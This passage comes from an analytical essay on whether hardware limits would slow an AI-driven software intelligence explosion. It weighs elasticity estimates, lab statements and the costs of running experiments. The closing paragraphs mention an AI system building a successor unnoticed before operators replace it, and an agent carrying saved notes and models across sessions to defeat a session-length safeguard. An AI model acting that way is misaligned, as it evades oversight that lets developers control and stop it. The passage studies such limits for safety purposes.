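Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers from two versions of the formula. In the first, which counts all research computing alike, labour and computing power are substitutes. The second accounts for the growth of the most advanced models, which means full-scale experiments require more and more computing power. In that version they are complements, and a lack of computing power would hold research back.

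The disagreement is mostly about which experiments researchers need. If tests on small models reliably predict what will work on large ones, clever researchers can make do with little hardware, and the first version is closer to the truth. The second version is closer if important effects appear only at full scale. Data from four companies over eleven years are too limited to settle this, and they cover human labour, which may be a poor guide to AI labour.

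The research group Epoch AI has argued that hardware would probably become a bottleneck. It points out that many parts of the economy need their inputs in combination, and cites an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, as the table shows, even unlimited labour would speed research up less than tenfold. Epoch acknowledges that it knows of no good estimate for AI research itself.

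Tom Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion that needs no additional hardware. Davidson objects that the estimates from manufacturing don't cover a case where labour became thousands of times more abundant, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if it did. Researchers with that much labour could design experiments more carefully and look for methods that need less computing power. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same machines.

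An elasticity that holds for small changes in labour or computing power may be badly wrong for changes of a thousandfold or more, which is a reason for caution about low ceilings. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so it also limits the gains from computing power. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, it implies that a laboratory with today's researchers but only pocket calculators could never more than double its rate of progress, however much computing power it added. That is absurd, since modern AI would be impossible without large computers. But this argument doesn't show which way the error goes when labour is the input that grows.

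Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* distinguishes two obstacles: a fixed stock of hardware limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. More hardware removes the first obstacle, but it shortens a training run only to the extent that the work can be done in parallel. The paper concludes that both obstacles would slow progress but that there are plausible ways around them, such as using better algorithms to train an equally capable model in less time. Naam is more sceptical, and estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

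The companies' own statements suggest that computing power is scarce and that labour can partly make up for it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that it is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although better algorithms had contributed most of the recent gains in capability. In a survey at OpenAI, researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. (In a separate question, it was 40 percent of the team's staff.)

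An unplanned test at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on Astra models, and the number of graphics processors assigned to that work fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved other projects onto the freed processors, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. They apparently had plenty of useful experiments waiting for hardware.

METR, by contrast, saw no evidence that computing power, data or a lack of new ideas would seriously slow Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic removed the analysis of these bottlenecks from the public version.

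### When patience helps

A company in a race wants results soon, but a system with plenty of time can run its experiments one after another. Total computation is the speed of the hardware multiplied by the time it runs. The *Athanor* agents used about 3,100 GPU-hours in four days, which a single GPU could match in about four months. An agent that controlled one GPU for ten years could repeat the whole project 28 times. Limited hardware therefore only delays a system that has enough time, provided that each experiment fits on its machines.

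One GPU would take far too long to train the largest models. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 8,000 years to do 10^26. It would break down long before then, and it would also lack the memory to hold a very large model, so it would have to keep loading parts from a disk. In practice, a system trying to build a successor of that size needs more hardware, and more thinking can't replace that hardware unless it leads to a far more efficient method. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes AI development, in simplified form, as a sequence that begins with building a large computer.

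Unskilled methods usually need the most computation. Each AutoML-Zero run used about 137 years of processor time to find a short learning algorithm that an expert could have written in a day. A weak system is likely to reach the hardware limit sooner than a strong one because it must make up for a lack of good ideas by running more experiments.

Money sets a similar limit if the system has to rent its machines, because a fixed budget buys the same number of hours at a given price no matter how long the system waits. Costs added up quickly in METR's experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder, people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each further 1 percent gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. The best two AI models gained only about 1 and 1.5 percent within their budgets. The apparent gains of two older models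 turned out to be noise.

Running longer also loses its value when others can act first. If a system needs six years to build a successor, other developers will have released many stronger models by then, and the successor may be obsolete. The system's operators may also notice what it is doing or replace it. A mild optimizer with a modest task, such as painting a car, has no competitor to beat, so delay might matter little by its own standard. But its user is unlikely to let it run for years.

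Developers can use the time that experiments take as a safeguard. If they stop each agent session after a week, the agent can complete at most 16 successive ten-hour training runs per session, however fast it thinks. The limit fails if the agent can save its notes and trained models for the next session, because it can then continue the experiments where it left off.
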